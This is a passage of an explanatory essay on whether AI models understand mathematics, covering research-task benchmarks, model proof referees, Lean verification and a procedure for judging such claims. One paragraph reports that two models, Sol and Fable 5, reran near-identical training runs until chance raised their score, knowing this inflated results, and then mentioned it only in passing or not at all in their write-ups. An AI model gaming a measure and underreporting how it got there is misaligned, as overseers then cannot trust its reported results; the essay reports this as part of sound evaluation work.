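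Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15 percent when training times were equal and only legitimate improvements counted. Sol seems to have achieved that 15 percent by copying older methods it already knew.

The training data for newer models probably included descriptions of SDPO, but the models still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match SDPO's score even when it was given the paper. So part of the difficulty was getting an idea to work after having it.

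*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

These results are a reason not to assume that a model that finds new proofs can do research in general. But the two studies cover only three research tasks, so they don't show that it never can. SDPO is also a published success, and most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too. The kind of work may also matter, because a model can test a step in a proof by reasoning about it, while a training experiment takes hours of computing and gives noisy results.

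### Finding errors

A model that understands a proof should notice when a step fails. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models to judge proofs written by models and compared their reasons with those of experts. The models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, and models that reasoned better in general were not always better judges. Some also reached the right verdict for a wrong or incomplete reason. A test that counts only verdicts gives full marks to a model that rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error, so its scores considerably overstate models' ability to judge proofs.

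In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a simple model referee caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. With so few proofs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The invalid proofs that got through stated false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a form that looked rigorous. A version that checked every step separately failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

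*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used a harder test, made from papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with the findings of eight runs combined, the model referees missed about 40 percent of the known errors. They also reported several other errors per paper that matched no correction, though some may have been real.

A wrong verdict may also reflect the prompt rather than a lack of mathematical ability. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared language models as judges of competition proofs. Small open models were at most about 10 percent less accurate than the leading models, but up to 25 percent less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With specialised prompts, one of the small models did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It already had the necessary mathematical ability, but didn't reliably use it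 when given only a general instruction to judge the proof.

People working with models and Lean have done much better. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis into Lean. They found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

A model can recognise an error and still not report it. When Sol and Fable 5 made little progress in Epoch AI's test, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both models would have got full marks on a test that measured only whether they could recognise the problem.

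### Posing questions

There is hardly any systematic evidence on whether language models can pose good questions. Most tests give the model a question. Bolzano's agents collected thousands of questions, but from papers that people had written. The best example is the zeta-zero run, in which Claude turned a hopeless request into a problem it could solve, although the proportion of zeros on the critical line was already a well-known target. Tamara Kolda, who contributed a question to First Proof's first round, complained that the AI had no opinion of its own, which made it a poor collaborator.

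Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (reported in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Such claims are slow to test. Specialists can rate a conjecture without knowing who proposed it, but often they can tell whether a definition was worth making only after others have used it for years.

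### Did the checker or the expert do the understanding?

People often argue that, although a combined effort produced the mathematics, the understanding came from someone or something other than the model. This argument is convincing for FunSearch, where a larger model brought no benefit and the scoring program determined which suggestions were kept. It also applies to some steered sessions, where an expert who can recognise a wrong step may supply most of the understanding, much as Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly gave the horse the answers.

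The unit distance run is a direct counterexample. No checker scored the model's partial attempts, no mathematician guided it, and the experts read the proof only after it was finished. OpenAI's staff did choose which output to send them, but picking one output from 1,000 conveys at most ten bits of information. That is about enough to specify two letters of the alphabet, and far too little to specify a proof several pages long.

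If a model solves a new problem without further help, the ability it uses is its own, even if checkers and experts helped during its training. That earlier help does matter, and Tao notes that models learn from theories that people have spent centuries rebuilding into usable form. But human mathematicians also learn from textbooks and from teachers who mark their exercises, and we don't credit the teacher with whatever a student proves later.

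In the Riemann case, the expert, Alpöge, gave Claude much of the credit. Alpöge's testimony to Claude's insight, in the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, deserves weight because nobody else watched the work so closely, and because supervisors judge a student's understanding in much the same way, from the suggestions the student makes. Still, a good suggestion, such as the length of the chain of theta lifts, can come from a loose analogy as well as from understanding the problem. The exchange around the suggestion would show whether Claude gave a reason for the length or only stated it.

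### Does success by any means show understanding?

Solving problems that defeated specialists does not by itself show that a model understands them. The program that tries every arrangement of dominoes also solves its problem, but nothing it finds helps it with the next board. An even simpler program could output a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis by printing Alpöge's 17 million lines from a disk, and nobody would say that it understood prime numbers.

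Success is stronger evidence of mathematical judgement when blind search couldn't have achieved it. Suppose a proof requires 30 decisions with ten options each, which makes $10^{30}$ combinations. A model that finds the proof within 20 million tokens has tried almost none of them. It must have had some way to tell good options from bad ones, unless it remembered the proof or somebody supplied it. Finding the proof doesn't show that the model could explain its choices.

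A proof that nobody can explain is therefore compatible with either view. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, because they have too many cases and connections. If AI produces proofs of the second kind, mathematicians will know important statements are true without knowing why. A model might follow such a proof even if people can't, but people would need other evidence to believe that it does, such as correct predictions about variants they can check.

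### Judging the whole system

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. One reply is that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rule book and notes does. One could similarly treat the model, the harness, the checker and perhaps the mathematician as one system and ask what that system understands.

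For someone who only wants a reliable answer, the system is the right thing to judge. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, was more trustworthy than the model inside it because Lean rejected proofs that relied on invented lemmas.

It is difficult to decide what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the mathematician, it trivially understands mathematics, because the mathematician does. Anyone who includes Lean but leaves out the people who wrote Mathlib has to justify that choice. A claim about a system is informative only if its parts are specified and the same system can be tested on another problem. Others can test "GPT-6 Astra with this harness and 300 dollars" this way, but "Claude and Alpöge" is much harder to test again.

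Epoch AI uses a stricter rule in its collection of open problems, counting a problem as solved by AI only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It relies heavily on what the human authors say. In one case, an author thought it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI didn't count the solution. This rule prevents exaggeration, but it gives a model no credit for its part in a close collaboration. The Riemann proof might not count under this rule, since Alpöge takes credit for directing the work towards the two ideas that the proof combines.

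### A procedure for judging a claim

Anyone who reads that a model "understands" some mathematics can go through these steps:

1. Decide which of the five abilities the claim is about.
2. Find out whether the answer is correct and whether it answers the intended question.
3. List the mathematical information people supplied, including the choice of problem and of output.
4. Find out what guided the search, how many attempts it took, and whether the model could have remembered the answer.
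5. Look for a separate test of the ability in question, such as a changed problem or an expert's questions about the proof.

The table applies the procedure to AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya set, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

| | Kakeya set (scored search) | Riemann hypothesis (steered) | Unit distance (unguided) |
|---|---|---|---|
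| Correct answer to the right question? | Yes, with a Lean proof | Yes, with several independent checks | Yes, by expert reading and later a Lean proof with two assumed theorems |
| Information from people | A scoring program and any advice in the prompt | Two ideas to combine and the full-scale setting, by Alpöge's account | A collection of problems and the choice of this output |
| What guided the search | A score for every candidate | Alpöge; the role of Lean along the way is not public | Only the model's own reasoning |
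| Risk of recall | Real, since it refined a known bound | Low for the whole proof | Low for the whole proof |
| Separate tests | None of the model that wrote the program; Deep Think proved the result | An extension to the generalized hypothesis; expositions that nobody has yet tested on readers | Success rates on the same problem, but no changed problem |
| What the evidence supports | The system finds good constructions | Claude supplied important steps of a correct proof | The model can find a plan for a hard problem and carry it out |

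The Kakeya result supports the weakest claim about the model because the search relied so heavily on the score to select candidates, even though a program can check the set for any given prime. The unit distance result supports the strongest claim, but only as what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls an existence proof. It shows that an AI can make a major contribution on its own, but not how often.

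For the Riemann hypothesis, a specialist could learn more about the model's understanding by questioning it for an afternoon than by checking the Lean file again. The specialist could ask a fresh copy of the November model, without access to the proof, how long the chain of theta lifts should be and why, then pose a version of the problem for which √X is the wrong length.
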